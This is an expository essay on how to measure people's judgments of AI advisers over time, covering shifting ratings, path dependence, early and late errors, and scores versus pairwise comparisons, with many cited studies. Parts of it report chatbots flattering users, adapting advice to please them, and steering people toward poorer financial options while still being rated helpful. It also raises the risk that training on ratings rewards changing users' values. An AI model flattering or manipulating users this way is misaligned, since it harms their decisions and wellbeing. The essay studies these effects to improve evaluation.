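If a user's ratings change because the user has learned something, that is a good reason to trust the last rating over the first. If they change because novelty is wearing off, the last rating is at least a better guide to how the user will feel next month. But if the adviser has changed what the user values, the last rating partly reflects that influence. Suppose people come to want flattery after a month with a flattering chatbot, and bluntness after a month with a blunt one. Each chatbot would then get high final ratings from its own users, and the ratings couldn't show which was better. Training models on those final ratings might also reward them for changing what users value.

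Later ratings can still be more useful than first ones. A good teacher also changes what a student values, and the student's later opinion of the teaching is usually worth more than her opinion on the first day. To tell a good change from a bad one, a developer needs evidence from outside the rating, such as whether people made better decisions or would have welcomed the change if told about it beforehand. In the four-week trial, users of the warm versions ended up about 6 points out of 100 more interested in future AI companionship than users of the cool ones, but they were no healthier emotionally or socially, so their greater interest is poor evidence that they had benefited.

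### How long to wait and what to record

The trials suggest a reasonable minimum number of sessions, though no fixed number is enough for every adviser. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they got to know a new chatbot over four weeks. At first they carried over their impressions of the old one. In the second week, the difference between their ratings of the two widened significantly on 16 of 22 measures. A study that stops after a few days may therefore measure what people expect of chatbots generally.

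Two weeks can still be too short to estimate the size of a difference. The straight lines that Kirk and colleagues fitted to the four-week trial imply that the warm versions led in engagingness by about 9.6 points at the fifth session, 7.8 at the tenth and 4.2 at the twentieth, though the real change may have been faster early on. A sensible plan for a chatbot that people use daily is to collect ratings at the first session, then at the end of each week for four weeks, and to continue if the difference between advisers is still changing. Studies of people who use an adviser once a week will need to run longer. Any of these studies also needs enough participants to detect small changes. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, in a trial with roughly 400 people per version.

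Raters should use the same few scales, with the same wording, every time. They should be asked separately how engaging and how helpful the adviser is, since those ratings followed such different patterns. For personal advice, it is also worth asking each time whether people feel understood and whether they intend to act on the advice, and adding the question about seeking advice from friends and family. At the start and the end, everyone should also rate the same small set of unfamiliar replies without knowing which adviser wrote them. If users of different advisers rate these replies alike at first but differently at the end, their standards may have changed along with their opinion of their own adviser.

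Questions about wanting more, such as whether someone would miss the adviser, should come well before the end of the study, because people answer them differently on the last day than in the middle. It also helps to record what people do when they aren't being paid. Participants in the four-week trial earned £12 an hour and a bonus for completing each week, so their good attendance is weak evidence of how much they wanted to talk to the chatbot. A developer could leave access open for two weeks after the paid sessions and count how often people return.

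The results should report continued use separately from liking. The woman with two job options might decide in ten days, think well of the chatbot and stop opening it. Another user might open it every night while enjoying it less and less. An engagement score based on visits would rank the second user above the first.

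## Measuring preferences over a series of decisions

When someone uses two chatbots for advice over a series of decisions, a developer can infer what she thinks of them from her behaviour. The developer can record how often she opens each chatbot and how much she changes her plans after reading its advice. These two measures don't always match each other, or what she says about the chatbots.

Researchers can measure the influence of advice by asking for a decision before the advice and again after it. If someone first plans to invest £40, reads advice to invest £80 and settles on £60, she has moved £20 out of a possible £40, which gives a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she followed it fully. The score doesn't measure whether £80 was a sensible amount.

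### Picking an adviser for a new task

People often choose an adviser for a new problem because of how it handled earlier ones. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied this with 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants first answered a questionnaire about their values, such as achievement, security and care for the people close to them. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots side by side. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation for work. For a participant who put caring for friends above achievement, the replies were as follows:

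- The adviser that matched her decision and her reasons told her to go, because being there shows that she cares.
- The adviser that matched only her decision told her to go, because it would strengthen her reputation.
- The adviser that matched only her reasons told her to stay at home, because she can sustain a friendship better if she doesn't overextend herself.

Each adviser followed the same pattern in all eight dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants picked the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own. They chose the adviser that matched only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent.

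Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if it appeals to their values. But two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so the choices of people who favoured it were split between them. Those two advisers together received 60 per cent of the choices. Anyone who leaned towards the other option had only one adviser to pick. The researchers inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire without asking what they would do, so some participants probably did lean towards that other option.

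Participants then chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job applicants. They decided which adviser they would consult, which they would let draft a message for their review, and which they would let act on their behalf. The adviser that matched both decision and reasons led the one that matched only reasons by 6 percentage points, after trailing it by 8.3. That lead was too small to distinguish from zero. The shift was clearer, at 12.9 points among the 114 people who picked an adviser for at least one new task, with a plausible range from 5.0 to 20.6.

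People could reasonably care more about an adviser's decisions when it might act for them, but two other things changed at the same time. In the first part, participants could read what each adviser said about the dilemma in front of them. For the new tasks, they had to rely on their impressions and a recap of the earlier replies. They could also now decline all three advisers, and did so in 12 per cent of choices about consulting, 27 per cent about drafting and 38 per cent about acting.

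The option to decline matters because the researchers left out declined choices when they compared advisers. For example, 100 choices might divide 40, 31 and 29, as in the first part. If people decline 15 of the 40 choices that would have gone to the adviser that matched only their reasons, its share falls from 40 per cent to 25 out of 85, or 29 per cent. The share of the adviser that matched both rises from 31 to 36 per cent, although people like it no more than before.

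Declining probably doesn't explain the whole shift. For consulting, the gap between these two advisers moved by about 15 points. Even if every declined choice would have gone to the adviser that matched only reasons, the gap would have moved by only about 12. But this is weak evidence, because the estimate for consulting has a margin of error of more than 9 points either way. A better test would offer "none of them" in both parts and show half of the participants the advisers' replies to the new tasks. The tasks were also hypothetical, and people might choose differently if a chatbot were really going to send the message.

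### When one conversation affects the next choice

A person's choice can also depend on which adviser she used last time, which researchers call path dependence. In the emotional-support experiments by Shi and colleagues, people were more likely to choose AI next time if they had talked to the chatbot rather than a stranger, even when they had originally asked for a human. The reported coefficients imply that the odds of choosing AI were roughly three times as high after talking to the chatbot for people who had asked for a human, and about four times as high for people who had asked for AI.

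Ratings of the conversations followed a different pattern. People who had asked for AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a stranger. People who had asked for a human and got AI did not, although they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model's empathy scores for the chatbot's replies did not differ between the two groups, so the difference in ratings probably came from what people expected or wanted. A company that collects ratings only from people who chose to open its chatbot may therefore get a flattering average. It would also miss the other result, that people who hadn't wanted the chatbot became more willing to choose it.

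Participants made that later choice straight after a five-minute conversation, so the effect could have faded within the hour. The 28-day study with OpenAI is a better test of whether it lasts. Before and after the 28 days, its participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose to talk to a human.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
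|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything the user liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, yet 31.6 per cent of the personal group would have chosen AI at the start, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, about 330 people each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. One possible cause is dropout, since 2,539 people enrolled and the analysis covers 981. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The study also recorded what people said they would choose but didn't track whom they actually turned to.

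Path dependence makes a log of choices harder to interpret. If someone starts with adviser A because it came with her phone and then uses it for ten decisions, the log shows ten choices of A, but the first may have caused most of the others. A developer who wants to compare two advisers should randomly assign which one each person uses first. The analysis should also treat each person, rather than each choice, as one observation, as with the ratings in the browser study.

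### Preferring one adviser and following the other

People also follow advisers they say they would rather not have. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, asked more than 1,250 people whether they wanted investment advice from a human or from AI. Participants made an investment decision, received advice from a randomly chosen source, and could then revise the decision, with real money at stake. Most preferred human advice but moved just as far towards AI advice as towards human advice, according to a Ukrainian news report, Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*. A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes what were probably the first two of these experiments. In one, 138 people received advice over 32 rounds, and in the other, 578 people received it over 26. If so, the result covers a long series of decisions.

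People's ratings of moral advisers can also differ from how much the advice influences them. In Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found AI equally persuasive on everyday dilemmas. In a trivia experiment described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*, people rated humanlike agents more highly, but the more humanlike they found an agent, the less they changed their answers to match it.

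Asking people whether the advice affected them doesn't solve the problem. HeadTopics' *ロンドン大学シティ研究*, a Japanese summary of the City St George's research, mentions an earlier experiment on moral advice from ChatGPT. About 80 per cent of participants said the advice had not influenced them, but their judgments showed that it had.

A stated preference also depends on whether people have read any advice yet. In the three experiments in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser beforehand, most picked the professional. The researchers think people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. A preference recorded before then mostly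 reflects the adviser's reputation.

Conversely, people can rate AI advisers higher than human ones without any detectable difference in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. People rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The average pledge was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of the differences between these averages was statistically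 significant.

The transcripts suggest why people rated the AI and human advisers differently but donated similar amounts. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and offered more facts and reasons. But when advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people had little reason to donate differently. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. It affirmed what the person had done or planned in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers.

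Only 64 per cent of the people in this experiment who talked to a human believed that they had, although the main results were the same when Maier and colleagues left out the doubters. The experiment also can't rule out a moderate effect, because the reported statistics imply that people who talked to the AI could plausibly have given anything from about £10 less to £1 more than people who received no advice.

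An AI system that is trying to raise donations can have a large effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus, with professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. People gave 14.7 pence more after talking to the AI and also rated it more highly, so ratings and behaviour agreed in this case. The lottery experiment may therefore have found no effect because people received similar advice, and its result shouldn't be taken as a general limit on what AI advisers can do.

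Neither how much people like advice nor how much it influences their choices measures its quality. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that about 64 per cent picked the better fund without advice. The figure rose to 87 per cent when a chatbot recommended that fund and fell to 34 per cent when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not measurably reduce its influence.

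Ratings may not reveal such an adviser either. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* describes experiments in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions. When the AI pushed the poorer options, participants chose them about five to eight times as often and still rated the AI as "very helpful". A developer who counts how often people follow an adviser should therefore separately count how often following the advice was the right choice.

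### Early and late mistakes

Over a series of decisions, people also find out when an adviser is wrong, and their reaction can depend on when the mistake happens. In 2015 the marketing researcher Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion". Live Science's *Some people love AI, others hate it. Here's why* summarises their work as showing that people often prefer flawed human judgment to an algorithm, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a single mistake.

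Later researchers varied the timing of the mistakes. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these experiments. In one, Nourani and colleagues (2020) used an AI system that identified arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. The order of its errors affected trust among people who knew the subject but not among novices, perhaps because novices couldn't recognise the errors. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2021) gave people accurate or inaccurate housing recommendations at different points and also found that first impressions affected trust. In another experiment, early errors reduced people's reliance on a system for a long time, while late errors reduced it only briefly.

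So later correct answers don't fully make up for a bad start. But these were narrow systems, and the effect may be smaller for a chatbot that can admit a mistake and explain it, or larger if a fluent explanation had raised expectations. People can also form an impression before the first answer. Chu and colleagues described the AI in a job-interview trainer as basic to some people and advanced to others. Those who read the advanced description agreed more with its feedback and were more willing to use it. Researchers comparing two advisers should therefore introduce both in the same words.

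A small example shows how much the timing of a rating can matter. Advisers A and B each help a user with the same ten decisions, and each is right eight times. A is wrong on the first two and B on the last two. The user learns the result of each decision immediately and rates each adviser by the percentage of its advice that has been right so far. She may count all decisions equally, give more weight to recent ones (1 for the first decision, 2 for the second and so on up to 10), or give more weight to early ones (the same weights in reverse).

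| What the user gives most weight to | A after decision 3 | B after decision 3 | A after decision 10 | B after decision 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions equally | 33 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Recent decisions | 50 | 100 | 95 | 65 |
| Early decisions | 30 | 100 | 65 | 95 |

Suppose the user weights the ten decisions from 1 for the oldest to 10 for the most recent, so that the weights add up to 55. A loses 1 + 2 = 3 points and scores 52/55, or 95 per cent, while B loses 9 + 10 = 19 points and scores 36/55, or 65 per cent.

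After the third decision, every kind of user ranks B first. After the tenth, depending on the kind of user, the two are level, A leads by 30 points, or B leads by 30 points, although the advisers are equally accurate. The research on early errors supports the last row of the table, where B leads. But if a late error reduces reliance only briefly, a rating taken straight after decision ten will measure reliance on B when it is lowest, and the result may look more like the middle row, where A leads. Asking again after a few more decisions would help to distinguish these two cases.

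The remedy is to shuffle the ten decisions separately for each user. Each adviser then has an 8 in 10 chance of being correct at any position in the series. Averaged over many users, both advisers score 80, whenever the developer asks for ratings and however users weight the decisions. Individual users will still disagree, because after three decisions about 47 per cent of them will have seen no mistakes from a given adviser and one in 15 will have seen both of its mistakes. Early ratings therefore vary more from person to person, so the developer needs more people to estimate the average precisely.

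Shuffling works only when the decisions don't depend on each other. A user can't choose a mortgage before choosing a house, for example. Shuffling also doesn't cancel out mistakes an adviser makes because it hasn't yet learned enough about its user. These will come early in any order, and they should count against the adviser because real users will encounter them too. Mistakes also differ in seriousness, whatever their order. If A's two errors concern where to have lunch and B's two concern a pension, the advisers are equally accurate, but B's errors matter far more.

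## Choosing between scores and comparisons

A chatbot's reply can get the higher score and still lose a direct comparison. Suppose the woman choosing between a promotion and a new job asks two chatbots for advice. The first reply is tidy and covers the commute, the new manager and her career prospects. The second covers the same points and also compares the two salaries, but one of its paragraphs is clumsy. If she reads only one reply, she may give the first a higher score than she would have given the second, because a clumsy paragraph is easier to notice than a missing salary comparison. If she reads both, she can see what the first left out, and she will probably prefer the second.

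### Why seeing an alternative changes the judgment

Researchers have also found such reversals with ordinary goods. Hsee (1998) had people judge two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who judged the sets separately thought better of the smaller set, but those who saw them together preferred the larger one. The larger set is hard to argue against, since its owner could throw away the broken pieces and still have seven more than the owner of the smaller set.

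Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many similar studies. They call judging options one at a time separate evaluation, and judging them together joint evaluation. They explain the reversals with the evaluability hypothesis, the idea that people who see only one option rely on features that are easy to judge alone, even if other features matter more. Anyone can tell that a broken plate is bad, but few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot.

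An earlier experiment by Hsee (1996) used two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People valued the undamaged dictionary more when each person saw only one, and the larger dictionary more when they saw both. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) points out that most people have no idea how many words a good dictionary contains, so an entry count means little to them without another to compare it with.

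Completeness in advice works in much the same way. A second reply gives the reader a reference point for judging how much the first one covers. But this helps only where the replies differ. If two chatbots both wrongly claim that a television has 8K resolution, comparing their replies won't expose the error. If one of them says instead that the shop doesn't list the resolution, the buyer at least learns to check it.

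Comparisons also avoid the problem that some raters are stricter than others. If a strict rater gives one reply 3 out of 5 and a lenient rater gives another reply 4, the gap may come from the raters rather than the replies. A person who compares both replies applies the same standard to each.

The comparison is not always the more accurate judgment. Users normally read only one reply, so a small difference in tone can decide a comparison even though users might never notice it. But if a reply leaves out a salary comparison, the omission can harm the user whether or not she notices it. A developer should therefore trust a reversal more when it comes from a difference that affects the user's decision.

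### How often scores and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured the disagreement for answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and now long outdated language model. They hired 26 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirteen scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s made a tie.

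Across 500 pairs, the scores and the comparisons gave the same result 40.6 per cent of the time. The paper's headline is that they disagree in about 60 per cent of cases, but most of these cases are not reversals:

| Result from scores and from comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| One gives a tie and the other a preference | 45.0% |
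| They favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

Scores and comparisons would sometimes agree by chance even if they were unrelated. Scores gave a tie in 40.8 per cent of pairs and comparisons in 30.9 per cent, so both would give a tie by chance in 0.408 × 0.309, or about 12.6 per cent. Adding the pairs where both would favour the same answer by chance brings the total to about 33 per cent. The actual agreement, 40.6 per cent, is not much higher. Where both methods produced a preference, they favoured the same answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

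The scale probably caused many of the ties. About 80 per cent of answers scored above 4, and people often gave the maximum of 7. When two answers both get a 7, they tie even if one is clearly better, but a rater comparing them directly can still pick the better one.

Much of the remaining disagreement may be between people, since nobody both scored and compared. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the pooled comparisons of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". The match was 62.7 per cent. Counted the same way, the match between scores and comparisons was 63.1 per cent (40.6 + 45.0/2). Scores therefore matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second pools several people on each side, which should make the results steadier.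 The format may still have had an effect of its own, but 60 per cent is far too high an estimate of it.

The researchers also tried a third method, in which raters saw two answers together and scored both. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those from the separate scores in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. The paper doesn't make clear whether people or GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers also used as a judge, gave the side-by-side scores. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters attend to different qualities when they see two answers at once. That fits the evaluability hypothesis, because the scale stayed the same and only the presence of an alternative changed. But two rounds of separate scores might also disagree often when so many answers are close in quality. Without knowing how often, it is hard to say how much of the 58 per cent is due to seeing the alternative.

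According to the paper's abstract, people gave higher scores to denser answers but favoured accuracy when comparing. This makes sense if readers can see at once that an answer is packed with detail but notice a doubtful claim only when another answer contradicts it. But in the example discussed in the main text, the people comparing two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while the people scoring marked the dense answer down for its density and for apparently not following the instructions. The explanation is based on annotators' comments about a few such cases, so it is a reasonable guess about why the methods differ but shouldn't guide the design of a form.

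The choice of method can also affect which model wins a test. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. They had Alpaca write 64 answers to each of 553 instructions and used each reward model to select the best one. When people compared the selected answers with those from an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. The researchers conclude that each form of evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same form. However, the scoring result differs by only 0.7 points, which chance could easily produce with 553 instructions. The study does show that a large lead in comparisons can vanish in scores, so a team should choose its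 main measure before it sees the results.

### Lawyers comparing documents

Researchers can't tell whether scores or comparisons are more accurate unless they know which answer is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created the differences in quality themselves by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The levels differed in qualities such as analytical depth, precision and completeness.

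The researchers recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge documents for 30 tasks, such as drafting a letter that tells a client what it may not do before a merger closes. On some tasks, a lawyer scored three documents using a rubric, a list of specific points to award or deduct. On others, the lawyer compared the three documents in pairs. Comparisons favoured the document with the higher intended level 66.9 per cent of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.73.

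These results favour comparisons over these rubrics, which are much more elaborate than a score from 1 to 5. A simple score would take less time, and the experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be. The rubrics may also have included items that had little to do with the qualities the researchers varied. Documents from different levels received the same points on individual items about three-quarters of the time.

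Length might also have influenced the lawyers' choices, because Claude's document with the higher intended level was the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons. They can't have been choosing by length alone, or they would have favoured the higher level far more often than 66.9 per cent of the time.

To find out how much, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent document in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. The share of pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

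The researchers split the original preference into a part that depends on length, *L*, and a part that depends on everything else, *Q*. They assumed that reversing which document was longer would reverse *L* and leave *Q* alone:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3 and therefore Q = 7.0. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so length was associated with about 66 per cent of it. With length balanced, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent document 57.0 per cent of the time.

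Those figures apply to the 300 pairs that the lawyers judged again. If the same share held for all the comparisons, the advantage of 16.9 points would shrink to about 5.7, and the win rate would fall from 66.9 to about 55.7 per cent. On the Bradley–Terry scale, which turns choices into scores, the measured gap in quality between better and worse documents would shrink by roughly two-thirds, from ln(0.669/0.331) ≈ 0.70 to ln(0.557/0.443) ≈ 0.23.

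This estimate is rough because only 12 lawyers returned. The share that went with length could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 94 per cent, which puts the adjusted win rate between about 51 and 59.5 per cent. Comparing 55.7 per cent with the rubrics' 54.2 per cent is also unfair, because longer documents may have earned more points on the rubrics too, and the returning lawyers didn't repeat the rubric scores. The experiment doesn't show how large the advantage of comparisons would be if all the documents were equally long.

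The result doesn't show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten versions may have become better as well as longer. But if people tend to choose longer replies for whatever reason, training on their choices will reward length, even when it adds nothing. The test set should include plenty of pairs in which the shorter reply has the better content, and the developer should report the results for those pairs separately.

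### AI judges and irrelevant features

Another argument for scores comes from experiments with language models as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35 per cent of cases when the judges compared the two directly, but in only about 9 per cent when they scored each answer separately.

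A second test used pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, so the right verdict was a tie. Direct comparisons produced a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of cases, depending on the judge, whereas separate scores tied in 85 to 93 per cent. When one answer broke some of the instructions, the separate scores still usually showed it, and making the faulty answer more assertive hardly affected them. The same change made direct comparisons much less accurate when the answer broke only one or two instructions.

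It seems that a judge who has to choose between two equally good answers may base the choice on something irrelevant. People could do this too, though not necessarily as often. In the Alpaca experiment, people rated 30.9 per cent of pairs "equal", even though nobody had matched the answers for quality, so people seem much more willing than these models to declare a tie. A person can also recognise that two replies say the same thing in different tones and decide that the tone doesn't matter.

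People still favour flattery when they score replies separately. In the experiments on personal disputes, affirming replies scored higher even though each participant judged only one adviser. Flattery might have an even stronger effect when people compare replies side by side. To find out, researchers could write a plain and a flattering version of the same advice, randomly assign people to score one or compare both, and see which group favours the flattering version more.

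### When comparisons become expensive

In the legal experiment, lawyers took less than half as long to compare two documents as to score one with a rubric, but the number of pairs grows quickly as documents are added. Three documents require three judgments with either method, while eight require 28 comparisons or eight scores. At the experiment's median times, comparing every pair of five documents would take about 19 minutes and scoring all five about 24. Either method would take about 28 minutes for six documents. For eight, comparing would take about 54 minutes and scoring about 38.

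Popp, Keck and colleagues ran into this problem in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* They took eight texts from four language models and assigned five people to each of four methods. The table gives the average time per participant.

| Method | What the participant did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quality estimation | Scored each text from 1 to 5 on several qualities | 26 minutes |
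| Agreement with quality criterion | Said whether or not each text had each quality | 33 minutes |
| Best–worst scaling | Picked the best and worst from groups of four | 38 minutes |
| A/B testing | Compared all 28 pairs | 61 minutes |

Each comparison took about two minutes and scoring a text from 1 to 5 took about three, so comparing was quicker per judgment here too. But there were 28 pairs to compare, which made it the slowest method overall. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some started skimming, which must have made their later judgments less reliable.

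All four methods put GPT-4 first, but the order of the other models varied. Popp and colleagues also estimated that participant payments for a full study of the eight texts would be €69 for scores and €2,297 for comparisons. Most of that difference comes from an estimate that scores would need 13 people and comparisons 187. Those numbers could easily be wrong because the original study had only five people per method, so the measured times are better evidence. A team can also compare only a sample of the pairs and estimate the rest, provided the sample connects all the texts.

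The other two methods were spoken and written feedback, which participants gave alongside their ratings. Participants rarely used the comment boxes unless someone reminded them, but interviews revealed problems that the ratings didn't show. For example, nearly half of the participants didn't know how to judge whether a text was honest, because they thought honesty depended on the writer's intentions. Popp and colleagues recommend combining scores with supervised interviews. That is impractical for a large survey, but interviewing even five people beforehand would show whether raters understand the question.

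### One reply, one conversation or one week

The result of a comparison also depends on how much of each conversation the rater judges. Suppose the woman asks two chatbots whether to take the new job. Chatbot A asks what the jobs pay and whether she would have to move. Chatbot B recommends the new job straight away and gives four reasons. If she compares these two replies, she may well choose B, because A hasn't told her anything yet. Two messages later, A can take her answers into account, and she may find its advice much more useful. Training on choices between single replies could therefore teach a model not to ask questions.

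Comparing reply by reply yields ten choices from a ten-reply conversation instead of one, and each choice shows the developer which reply to encourage. These choices aren't independent, though. The conversation also usually continues from whichever reply the rater chose. After a few rounds, each adviser is answering questions that the other one prompted, so the choices no longer show how either would have handled the conversation alone.

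Comparing whole conversations requires a separate conversation with each adviser. If the woman talks to both, her second conversation will benefit from what she worked out in the first, so half the participants should start with each adviser. Another person could read the two transcripts instead, but he won't know everything that mattered to her. Either way, a judgment of the whole conversation can hide a serious error in one reply, particularly if the rest was pleasant.

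Comparing single replies can also mislead about an adviser's overall quality. Popp and colleagues deliberately picked a good and a bad text from each model. The best texts from some other models beat GPT-4's best, but GPT-4's worst text was better than theirs, and GPT-4 ranked first when the researchers averaged the two. A test that used only each model's best reply would have missed this consistency, which matters to someone who relies on the same adviser every day.

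After using two advisers for a week each, the user has to compare a recent experience with an older one that she only partly remembers, which gives her a much weaker reference point than two replies on a screen. It is better to collect scores after each session, using the same questions for both advisers, and ask for a choice at the end. Before she chooses, the form can show her a few saved replies from each adviser to similar questions. The developer should select these at random, since a striking example could easily determine her choice. The final choice is worth asking for because she may base it on something that no single reply shows, such as an adviser's habit of agreeing with her.

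### Asking which advice will help in the long run

Researchers can also ask raters to compare replies by their likely effect over time. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 people with jobs such as teaching, human resources and counselling. Each read two posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, with four replies to each post. Two replies were highly rated comments by forum members, and the other two came from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters didn't know who had written each reply.

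Raters first scored each reply separately for qualities such as likely effectiveness, clarity and support. Then they saw all four replies together and ranked them twice, first for overall effectiveness and then for long-term benefit. For the second ranking, they imagined that the person followed the advice consistently for the next few months.

The same people gave somewhat different answers in each format. In the separate scores, GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 on nearly every quality. In the rankings, the two were level for overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o led for long-term benefit, though that lead could be due to chance (p ≈ .08). Both models beat the forum comments in both rankings, by a wider margin for long-term benefit.

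The question seemed to matter more in a second experiment, in which 49 raters ranked edited versions of the replies. An AI-revised forum comment came first for overall effectiveness, and an AI-revised GPT-4o reply came first for long-term benefit. Length may again be part of the explanation. The AI's revisions nearly tripled the average length of the forum comments, from 113 words to 317. Another version of the same comments, which an AI revised using the earlier raters' suggestions, averaged only 120 words and came last in both rankings.

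Asking about the next few months may get raters to consider whether a plan is realistic as well as whether it sounds good. But a ranking by expected benefit is still a first rating, because the raters made their forecasts within minutes of reading the advice. They had no new facts when they answered the second question, and nobody checked whether the people who wrote the posts became more disciplined.

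The wording also gave raters conflicting instructions, first to assume that the person would follow the advice consistently and then to consider feasibility and motivation. Raters who accept the assumption might rank a very demanding daily routine first, although few people would keep it up. It would be clearer to ask separately how likely the person is to follow the advice and how much it would help if she did. Raters also answered the long-term question second, and the new instruction may have suggested that their first ranking needed changing. Giving half of them the questions in reverse order would test that.

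A developer can test such forecasts by keeping them and contacting the users a few months later to learn their results. If the replies that raters expected to help did lead to better results, the forecast could replace the slower measurement in similar cases. Kumar and colleagues caution that the question does not replace evaluating long-term safety.

### Using scores, comparisons or both

When a form asks for both scores and a comparison, the scores should come first, as they did in the self-discipline experiment. Once someone has read two replies together, she can't judge either as if she had never seen the other. Asking for scores first can also bias the comparison, because some people will choose whichever reply they scored higher just to be consistent. A team can check for this by having a separate group compare the replies without scoring them.

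The comparison should show the replies in random order and let people answer "about equal" or "both are poor". Without the second option, a rater who dislikes both replies has to record a preference for one. If a reply wins the comparison after getting the lower score, someone should check what it added. The reversal is well founded if the winner included a salary comparison that the other reply left out, but usually not if it only added 200 words on the same points.

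| What the developer wants to know | What to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Is the advice good enough to release? | Scores, with a description of what each level means | A comparison can have a clear winner when both replies are poor |
| Which of two similar models gives better replies? | Comparisons | Length and style can decide close cases |
| Does a reply leave out something important? | Comparison with a fuller reply | An omission that both replies share stays hidden |
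| Which part of a reply needs fixing? | Separate scores for specific qualities, with comments | Long rubrics take time and can miss what matters |
| How do six or more replies rank? | Scores, or comparisons of a sample of pairs | Comparing every pair tires raters |
| Which adviser do people prefer after a week? | Both: scores after each session and a choice at the end | The order of the advisers and fading memories |
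| Which advice will help more over several months? | Both, followed by a later check of the results | Until that check, the answer is a forecast |
| Are claims true that the rater can't check? | Neither: ask an expert or consult the records | Raters may all favour the same confident error |

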